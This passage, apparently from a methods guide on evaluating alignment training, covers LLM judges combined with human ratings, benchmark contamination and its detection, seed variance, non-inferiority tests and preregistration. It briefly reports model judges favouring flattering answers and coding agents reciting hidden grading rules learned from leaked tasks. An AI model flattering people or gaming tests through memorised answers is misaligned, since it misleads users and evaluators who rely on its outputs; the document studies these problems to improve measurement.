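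Some raters have a chatbot do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had seen AI-written ones. The problem may still be rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, with their 712,930 submissions and found that AI assistance was rare. But these workers had all donated their chat histories, and people who cheat a lot may be less willing to do so.

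Raters are probably less likely to use a chatbot when choosing between A and B than when writing reasons, because clicking an option is usually quicker than consulting a chatbot. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) told raters not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. These precautions matter a great deal when researchers use human labels to validate an AI judge. If raters consult the same model that serves as the judge, their labels will overstate how well the judge agrees with people.

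Korean readers' opinion is the standard for whether an email sounds rude in Korean, but a reference answer is a better guide to whether a medicine is safe. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that model judges favoured flattering or overly agreeable answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, Kirk and colleagues point out that what people prefer can conflict with their own interests or with other people's, so high ratings are not always a good reason to train a model to give an answer.

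### Combine a human sample with a judge

The judge can score everything while people score a random sample in each group. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out how to combine the two:

estimate = average predicted rating over all N items + average of (human rating − predicted rating) over the n items that people rated

The prediction is the expected human rating given the judge's score. The second term removes the judge's average error, much like the simpler win-rate correction described earlier. Because the human sample is random, a bad judge saves less work but doesn't bias the result.

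Kim's formula for the variance can be rearranged to give the size of the human sample:

n = n* · (1 − R²) / (1 − R² · n*/N)

Here n* is the number of human ratings that would be needed without a judge, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge predicts. For a win rate near 50%, an n* of 200 gives a margin of error of about 7 points. With 1,000 judged items per community, correlations like those of Ochieng and colleagues would give these sample sizes:

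| Community | Correlation between judge and people | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.85 | 65 |
| Hausa | 0.74 | 102 |
| AmaXhosa | no reliable correlation, so treated as 0 | 200 |

Having the automated judge score more Luo stories helps, but people still have to rate at least 56, however many the judge scores. A constant error, such as the judge always scoring 40 points too high, does no harm because the human ratings correct for it.

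R² has to be estimated from a pilot, and a small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate. If a pilot with 40 stories measures a correlation of 0.85, the true correlation could easily be 0.73, which would raise the required Luo sample from 65 to 105. It is safer to plan for the lower correlation.

Kim also shows how to use fewer human ratings by sampling more heavily where the judge predicts them poorly. If the judge's R² is 0.8 for 500 items and 0.3 for another 500, then 33 human ratings from the first set and 61 from the second are as informative as 200 without a judge. That precision applies only to the overall average, so a claim about each country needs the full sample in each country.

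Whether to collect several ratings per item depends on the claim. For ranking systems on a fixed budget, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more items once was better than rating half as many twice. For measuring the spread of opinion, as in distribution matching, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 to 100 raters per item often worked best, far more than the usual three to five.

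The sample-size formula also treats every rating as independent, which isn't true when one person supplies many of them. In simulations where the same people rated comments in batches, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy if they ignored the batches, and 2,500 if they accounted for them. The 200 AmaXhosa ratings should therefore come from as many people as possible. If only five raters are available, 200 ratings will not be enough.

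## Rule out leaked test questions

Good raters and careful marking are no help if the model learned the test questions during training.

### How the questions get in

Most benchmarks are public, so a web crawl for pretraining text can pick up the test files. It can also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the questions, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out. Some developers add test questions to the training data on purpose. Lambert also describes how people paste test questions into a chatbot and their conversations later become training data.

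Preference data can contain test questions too. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, reports removing 48 overlaps with three test sets. It didn't check other tests thoroughly, and advised users to do so. The Tülu 3 team later found that UltraFeedback's prompts overlapped with TruthfulQA, so a paper that trains on UltraFeedback and reports a gain on TruthfulQA needs to show that the overlap didn't cause it. The same problem affects tests of reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that a dataset called Preference 700K matched 800 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

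Practising for a test is different from contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes it as training on similar questions or tuning a model to the expected answer format. Li's 51 algorithms are an example, since they were trained on GSM8K's training questions and tested on its separate test questions. This is legitimate, but the resulting scores may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

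Altering test questions can reveal whether a model has practiced on the originals. The study ran two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, which could also explain part of the drop. Hidden grading rules that appear in a model's reasoning are more specific evidence of contamination. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1.

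### Four open base models

The same study, from November 2026, looked for leaked questions in four open pretrained models. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it answered. A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options and correct answer, and no part of it was in the prompt.

The table shows the share of leaked questions on three of the 20 tests and the average score over all 20. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

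| Model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

It is hard to explain this away. ERNIE recited HumanEval problems in the order of the test file and even reproduced a typo.

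ERNIE's fall from first place to last depends on the scoring rule, which gives a model no credit for a leaked question even if the model could have solved it without the leak. On HumanEval, this rule lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.66%, which can't be a realistic estimate of its coding ability.

Another way to use the published percentages is to leave the leaked questions out instead of marking them wrong. On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%) but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). DeepSeek and MiMo both scored 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead there seems to come from the leak. But on OpenBookQA, ERNIE correctly answered 71 of the 73 questions that had not leaked. Without the leaked questions, its average over all 20 tests would be about 84, still the highest of the four models.

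That figure is probably too high, because a model that recites a test file in order has probably seen the whole file, including questions it did not recite when probed. ERNIE's score on clean questions is most likely between 69 and 84.

The adjustment also lowers the cleaner models' scores slightly too much. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often produce the other without having memorized it. The study notes this but still counts these matches as wrong answers, which accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

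### Does contamination cancel out?

If two methods start from the same contaminated model, it is tempting to think that the leak helps both equally. But

measured lead = true lead + (L_new − L_baseline)

where L is the number of points that leaked questions add to each trained model's score. The leak cancels only if the two values of L are equal.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested how L changes with training. They took four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models and trained two copies of each on 25 billion more tokens. For one copy, the first 2 billion tokens included the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a coding test, five times each. They then trained both copies further in the same way on clean data, using either imitation or reinforcement learning with GRPO.

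The contaminated model's scores jumped immediately after the leak. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, its advantage had nearly vanished, and a check at that point would have suggested that the leak did no harm. Further training restored the advantage, and the contaminated models then led by more than 2 points in every case but one, and by as much as 4.

Imitation usually produced a larger gap than GRPO on the leaked tests, but almost no gap on related tests that had not leaked. GRPO did produce a gap on the related tests, though a smaller one than on the leaked tests, which suggests that the model had learned something useful from the leaked questions. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, because the related test, GSMPlus, consists of altered GSM8K questions.

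So contamination doesn't necessarily cancel out. If a leak adds 4 points under one method and 2 under another, it creates a 2-point lead, more than the 1.2 points in the invented table. The experiment used neither DPO nor RLHF, so it doesn't show how large the difference between them would be. Its individual gaps are also imprecise. At 60% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, its formula gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points, before counting random variation between training runs. The better evidence is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

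### Forgotten answers that look like lost ability

Contamination could also distort the measurement of capability loss. Suppose the starting model has memorized some answers and alignment training makes it forget them. Its score falls, although it is no worse at solving new problems. Here is an invented case:

| | Public test | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74 | 65 |
| RLHF | 70 | 64 |
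| New method | 73 | 64 |

Suppose the new method loses 1 point on the public test where RLHF loses 4, but both lose 1 point on fresh questions. The new method has then preserved more memorized answers than RLHF, but no more capability.

There may be no direct test of this yet. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), provides the closest evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's solutions, with or without half the questions from six tests in the training data, and then applied GRPO with clean data.

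| Imitation data | Average before GRPO | Average after GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.41 | 40.53 | +2.12 |
| With leaked questions | 47.23 | 45.55 | −1.68 |

Someone who had only the second row would report that GRPO causes capability loss. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 2.1 points from the clean start and 1.0 from the contaminated one. Some of the tests have only 30 questions, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue that further training does not remove the effect of the leak, and the contaminated Qwen model did stay 5 points ahead after GRPO.

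A proper test would follow Kocyigit and Yildirim's design by making a clean and a contaminated copy of one model, applying both alignment methods to each, and checking whether the measured losses differ between the copies. Leaked questions could make the loss look too large or too small. It would look too small if the leak's effect were hidden in the starting model and resurfaced later.

### The dispute over Qwen

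The most disputed case is *Spurious Rewards*, a paper in which random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score. Part of the gain may be due to a starting score that was measured too low. Researchers disagree about what explains the rest.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the test in dispute, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

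They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. But the new problems were long calculations with awkward decimals, which is a different task from competition problems. Random rewards might have failed because Qwen was bad at that task rather than because it hadn't seen the questions.

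Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that the model's existing ability at the task is what matters. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Their best evidence comes from the Operation puzzles in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles. Both models did well on these with several attempts, but neither could complete a single truncated question exactly.

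| Model and puzzles | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Cipher | 4.8 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Cipher | 8.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Random rewards helped with the Operation puzzles, which the models could already often solve, but not with the Cipher puzzles, which they couldn't. For Llama, almost all of the benefit may come from better formatting, because rewarding format alone did nearly as well. For Qwen, random rewards beat format rewards by 16 points, and no known leak explains that difference.

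Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and favored contamination as the explanation. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the probability Qwen assigned to the MATH-500 answers rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of questions and answers fell. Llama's probabilities did not diverge in this way. They also located the layers that seem to retrieve the answers, and could raise or lower Qwen's reliance on them. However, their experiments treat a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

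The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests. PPO and GRPO limit how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1, but the lower limit of 0.68 still applies. As *Reasoning or Memorization?* explains, random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so this bias doesn't arise. The effect is the same whether a token is likely because the model memorized the answer or because it is good at the task.

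Qwen2.5 clearly memorized much of MATH-500, but the KOR-Bench results suggest that random rewards can help even without memorization. Either way, a gain for Qwen on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. A paper that relies on such a gain should add a random-reward control, a second model family and a newer test.

### What detection methods can miss

| Method | Sign of a leak | Main weakness |
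|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | the training data and the test share long runs of words | misses paraphrases and translations, and needs the training data |
| Completion | the model finishes a truncated question | misses questions that the model knows but doesn't recite |
| Token probabilities | the model finds the test text unusually likely | later training can erase the difference |
| Altered questions | the score drops when the wording or numbers change | the altered questions may be harder |

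Overlap between training data and test questions doesn't always raise the score. *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed text that matched MMLU or HellaSwag questions from a pretraining dataset and retrained the model, and performance did not fall. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compared 44,000 benchmark questions with one model's pretraining data and found no significant overlap for most of them.

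A detector should first be tested on a model whose training history is known. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested its method on two OLMo models whose developers had disclosed training them on the practice questions of the MATH benchmark. For the older model, two of the method's four measures gave a confidence of only about 0.88, while the other two gave at least 0.995.

Reinforcement learning can hide the signs that a model was trained on leaked test questions. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on their contaminated Qwen model. They scored each by how often it rated a leaked question as more suspicious than one that hadn't leaked, so guessing would score 50%. After imitation training, the best detector averaged 89% and several simpler ones about 73%. The detectors did worse after GRPO on clean data, and their scores kept falling as that training continued. GRPO had made the model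 more confident about everything, so leaked questions no longer stood out, even though the model kept much of its inflated score.

The team traces this to the limits on each update described above, which PPO also uses. RLHF with PPO might therefore hide a leak that remains detectable after DPO. A detector could then flag the DPO model but miss the leak in the PPO model, even though both inherited it. It is safer to run the detector on the starting model.

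### Translations and cultural tests

An English detector can miss test questions that leaked in translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of the MMLU test. Scores on the English test rose for all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. A detector based on token probabilities did no better than guessing. The study lacks a control with unrelated Arabic questions, so some of the gain may come from extra training on questions rather than from the leak. In machine translation, *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that a model that has memorized the test sentences in one language can get inflated scores when translating into that language from many others.

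Older multilingual tests look the most affected by leaks. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) checked whether seven models did significantly better on original questions than on nine paraphrases of them. The models did so in 45.5% of model-language combinations on MGSM, a translated version of GSM8K, and 21.0% on its African counterpart, but in 1.0% on INCLUDE and 1.7% on Global MMLU.

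Those low figures are encouraging but don't prove that the newer tests are clean. At the usual 5% significance level, chance should flag about one combination in 20, so a rate of 1% suggests that the check misses some leaks. The check also depends on another model's paraphrases, which tend to be worse in low-resource languages. In a second method, models had to pick the original question from a list that included near-copies. In Amharic, the near-copies differed so little from the original that a low recognition score was almost no evidence of a clean test. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that low-resource languages may seem cleaner only because the detectors work less well there. Of the 23 recent model releases they reviewed, 87% reported no contamination analysis.

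Surveys raise a further problem, because both the questions and the results are public. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could reproduce the items of four well-known English questionnaires, apply their scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model might likewise match Japan's answers to the World Values Survey because the published results were in its training data. That match wouldn't show how the model would advise a Japanese user on a question outside the survey. A claim about steerability or distribution matching is more convincing if the test includes new questions, answered by local people whose answers are not yet online.

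### A procedure

1. **Search all the alignment data.** Include the demonstrations, the preference pairs and the data behind any reward model, and compare them with every test, in every language used. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a workable rule. A test question overlaps with a training example if more than half of its tokens lie in runs of eight that the two share. A dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of any test. On MMLU, 2% is about 280 questions, so it is better to remove every match. The rule also covers only prompts, so search the answers too. The report can be short: *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) states that the search removed 27 of 12,999 prompts and names the tests they matched.
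2. **Probe the starting model.** Give it truncated questions, and let it keep writing after an answer. Do this before alignment training.
3. **Add fresh or altered questions.** Use a test released after the starting model, or change the names and numbers in an old one, and have people check that the difficulty is similar. Compare the two methods' *losses* on the old and new questions, as in the invented table above. If the advantage exists only on the old ones, don't claim that the method preserves ability.
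4. **Repeat the main comparison on a cleaner starting model.** The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) released an open reinforcement learning setup for this purpose, and removed overlaps between its training questions and the model's earlier data. A second model family is useful even if nobody can inspect its data, since two families are less likely to have memorized the same questions.
5. **Report scores without the leaked questions.** Remove the same questions for every method, and give the original score, the score on the remaining questions and the number that remain. Marking leaked questions wrong is a useful worst case. If only a handful remain, as with ERNIE's six on HumanEval, replace the test.

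## Work out how large a difference the data can show

Even on a clean test, luck affects any score and therefore any difference between two scores. A 1.2-point lead is evidence of a real difference only if luck alone would rarely produce a lead that large.

### Three places where chance comes in

When researchers compare two training methods, chance affects the choice of test questions, the sampling of answers and the training. To account for all three, they need to test on multiple questions, sample multiple answers to each question and repeat the training runs.

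| Source of chance | How to repeat it | What the repeats reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | use new questions of the same kind, or estimate the effect from the spread of scores on the existing ones | whether the result would hold on another test of the same skill |
| Answers | have the same model answer the same questions again | how much of the score came from lucky or unlucky answers |
| Training seed | train again with another seed | whether the method is better, or only one model that it produced |

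Papers use "seed" both for repeated training and for repeated sampling from one trained model, so "averaged over 20 seeds" can mean that the model was trained only once.

Rerunning a test on the same questions can't show how much the choice of questions affects the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two hypothetical models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun gives the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points.

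Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from random variation in the answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the answers usually contribute more of the noise. On HumanEval's 164 questions, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

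Setting the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for averaging. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a zero temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn noise that averaging would remove into noise that averaging can't remove.

### A worked example with 1,319 questions

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right,

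standard error of one score = √( p(1 − p)/n ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319 ) = 1.1 points

when p is 80%. If two such models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or about 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it would be about ±3.1 points.

But the models answer the same questions, and many of those are easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If those make up a share q of the test,

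standard error of the paired difference ≈ √( q/n )

With q at 10%, the standard error is 0.87 points, and the interval narrows to about ±1.7 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take 1.96² × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 3,840 questions, nearly three times as many as GSM8K has.

The disagreement rate has to come from real results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between models and compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely. On GSM8K, the typical disagreement was 7.7%, and the middle half of cases ranged from 4.0% to 19.8%. Alignment training may well change more answers than compression. At 20% disagreement, the GSM8K interval would be ±2.4 points.

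Researchers can pair results without collecting more data, but only if they keep each model's result on each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) could not use paired tests because its records did not link results across conditions.

These formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but translations of the same question are not. MGSM has 250 questions, each in ten languages. For Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 items as separate and 1.62 points when treating each question and its translations as one cluster. Rewordings of a survey question cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

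### Train more than once

None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and built several new datasets to try to raise their scores. They later trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. In the low-scoring run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

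They give a formula for the number of training runs that each method needs:

runs = 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · s / Δ )²

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The two constants give a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With s at 4.4 points, as in the Greek runs, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method, and 3.2 points takes 40. Detecting the 1.2-point lead in the invented table would take about 280.

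The noise is sometimes smaller. Li measured a standard deviation of 0.6 points for DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With that much noise, six runs per method would be enough to detect a 1.2-point difference. The noise therefore has to be measured for each model and dataset, and three runs are too few to measure it well. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation behind the Greek result could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 28 points.

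A larger test doesn't reduce this noise between training runs, and results for groups can be noisier than the overall score. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained an English speech recognition model six times, with different random seeds. On recordings like those in the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 points of one another. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, they spanned 4.68 points, although the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

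Ginjala and colleagues also enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. More varied training data reduced that variation for most measures. Testing a claim that a method narrows the gap between cultures therefore requires training the model repeatedly with different seeds, even if its average score looks steady.

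Small gains are the most likely to disappear. The audit *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, September 2026) tested whether training makes a model follow a document that contradicts what it has memorized. The table shows the change from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Training | One run | Average of four seeds | 95% interval |
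|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a prompt that stresses evidence | +3.6 | +1.7 | −0.8 to +4.1 |
| DPO | +8.7 | +9.2 | +8.4 to +9.9 |

The 3.6-point gain had a p-value of 0.007. If the two models were equally good, the random choice of questions would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. That is decent evidence that this one trained model beat the starting model, but it doesn't show what another training run would produce.

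*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sensibly treats one run as enough to support a claim about speed but not a claim of a 2-point gain in accuracy.

### "No significant fall" does not mean "no fall"

A fall is statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. A small test, such as one with 50 questions, has a wide interval, which will usually include zero whether or not the model got worse. Finding no significant fall therefore doesn't show that a method preserves capabilities, because that result is easier to get with a smaller test.

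A non-inferiority test uses the margin m that the researchers fixed in advance. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a method passes if the whole 95% interval for the change in score lies above −m. Here are three invented results with a margin of 1 point and 10% disagreement:

| Questions | Measured change | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Within the margin? |
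|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 | −0.3 | −2.0 to +1.4 | no | not shown |
| 8,000 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 | no | yes |
| 40,000 | −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | yes | yes |

The first result fails the test because the data are compatible with a 2-point loss. The last one passes, although the model almost certainly got slightly worse.

Passing also takes some luck, so the test should be large enough to give a harmless method a good chance. Singh's formula for the number of questions is

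n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · q / m²

With 10% disagreement and a 1-point margin, the formula gives about 6,180 questions. A method with no true loss would then have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. (The intervals in the table are slightly stricter.) If the true loss is half a point, only half the margin is left, so the test needs about 24,700 questions for the same chance of passing. Singh applies the formula to equivalence, which requires ruling out a meaningful rise as well as a fall. With 6,180 questions, the chance of passing that test is only about 60%.

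The table accounts only for random variation in the questions and answers, so a pass applies to one trained model. For a claim about the method, the variation between training seeds also counts. If it adds a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval in the second row grows from ±0.7 to about ±2.1, and the result no longer passes. Passing would then take more training runs or a wider margin, because more questions wouldn't be enough.

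A margin can also be too wide to be informative. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 counted as performing equivalently in both.

Gupta and Gupta used a margin of 4.4 points, the gain they had observed from imitation training. Their test therefore shows that reinforcement learning had a smaller effect than imitation, which is all they claim, but it doesn't show that the effect was negligible.

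Whatever margin it uses, a paper should also report the smallest margin its data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, so that readers with other needs can compare it with their own limit. For the first row of the table, the smallest margin is 2.0 points.

### Many comparisons at once

Suppose a paper runs four ability tests in five languages and the new method makes no difference anywhere. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

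The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's version gives the same protection against false positives but is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, until a result exceeds 0.05. Gupta and Gupta tested five reinforcement learning variants, so their smallest p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.035 and the next from 0.027 to 0.11.

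The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it allows some false findings but is designed to keep their expected share below 5%. It ranks the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by k, and accepts every result up to that point. Suppose tests in ten languages give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, plus five above 0.2. Bonferroni accepts one result and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for languages that deserve a closer look, but an abstract that names one language as improved should rely on Bonferroni or Holm.

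When a study corrects strictly for multiple comparisons, finding no significant differences is weak evidence that the methods are equal, especially with few seeds. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study compares each of 19 variants with DPO, using five runs per method. A variant would need a lead of about 5.5 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, and one that was truly 3 points better would pass only about one time in ten. ORPO's 4.1-point lead in Li's study failed this kind of test.

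Corrections for multiple testing also make real losses harder to detect, which favors anyone who wants to report no harm. To support a claim that a method does no harm in any of ten languages, the method has to pass a non-inferiority test in every one. These tests need no correction, because one lucky pass isn't enough to support the claim, but they do need more data. If the results are independent, a harmless method with an 80% chance of passing in each language has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many questions per language, and small groups will often have too few.

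### What researchers usually report

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine mathematics models with 20 random seeds each. On two competition tests with 30 and 40 questions, the same model's score varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score on the 30-question test by up to 8 points.

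They then retested published models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek model. Most were not significantly better than the model they started from. Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on the 30-question test, against 28.7% for the starting model, although its developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. DeepScaleR improved clearly, to 37.0%. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains on ordinary pretrained models.

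The study is good evidence that many reported gains were within the noise, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails. Hochlehnert and colleagues had the models answer the questions several times but did not repeat the training, so even DeepScaleR's lead has been shown only for the one released model.

Repeated training is still uncommon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed papers on how reinforcement learning should credit the separate steps of a model's work. Only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and groups of agents reported repeated training. Of the 42 papers, seven repeated only the evaluation and half reported no uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample and few concern preference training, so these shares may not carry over to papers on alignment methods.

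Stated margins may be even rarer. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with published results on individual questions for the tests behind the claim. The mathematics has long been available, since all the statistical methods in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, are decades old.

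### Fix the plan and publish every test

Selective reporting can make one method look better even when every reported number is correct. Suppose two methods are equally good and a team compares them on ten tests, where the measured difference on each test has a standard error of 0.87 points. If the team reports only the five tests on which its method did best, its method will lead by about 0.6 points on average. Dropping bad seeds, trying several prompts or choosing the margin after seeing the results has the same effect.

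Advance registration makes such choices visible. Before training, the team posts a dated plan in a public archive. The plan should include:

- the starting model, the baselines and the number of training runs for each
- every test, language and group, with the prompts and marking rules
- one main measure, its margin, and the correction for the other comparisons
- the rules for excluding a failed run and for stopping

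The final paper then reports every planned result and labels anything else as exploratory. Ginjala and colleagues, for example, chose their main measure of unfairness before they saw any results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered targets for a later round of reinforcement learning, which fixed two of the three faults it was meant to fix. Obedience to the instruction "think in English" rose by 9.1 points, and they reported that this fell short of their target.

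Plans can change for good reasons. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of human ratings, studies models that use software tools. A reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the main results were in. The paper reports that the results pass it, but also states that the margin was added late and that nobody had shown that a 7-point difference is negligible.

Registration doesn't stop a team from choosing a uselessly wide margin, or from running the experiment first and registering afterwards. Publishing every test run, with the training logs and the results on each question, makes both problems easier to detect. It also lets other researchers calculate paired intervals, apply a stricter margin and count how many comparisons the team made.

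## Three published claims checked step by step

Of the three papers checked here, one reports no capability loss after preference training in ten languages, one reports reduced cultural misalignment, and one, from 2024, reports less social bias with no loss of ability. Each does at least one step better than most papers do.

### CONGRAD: no capability loss in ten languages

When a model is trained on several languages at once, an update that improves its answers in one language, such as Korean, may worsen them in another, such as German. In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) introduced a filter that drops the preference pairs most likely to cause such conflicts. They report that it "consistently outperforms strong baselines in both seen and unseen languages, with minimal alignment tax".

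The model produces its own training data. In each of five rounds it writes four answers to each of 1,000 prompts (100 per language) and grades them, and its best and worst answers form a pair for DPO. From the second round on, the filter does the following:

1. For each language, average the recent training updates into one direction, G.
2. Take each language's direction g, and wherever it opposes another language's direction G′, remove the opposing part: g ← g − (g·G′ / ‖G′‖²) · G′. For example, if g is (1, 1) and G′ is (−1, 0), this leaves (0, 1).
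3. Add up the ten corrected directions.
4. In each language, keep the half of the pairs whose own updates point most nearly in the combined direction.

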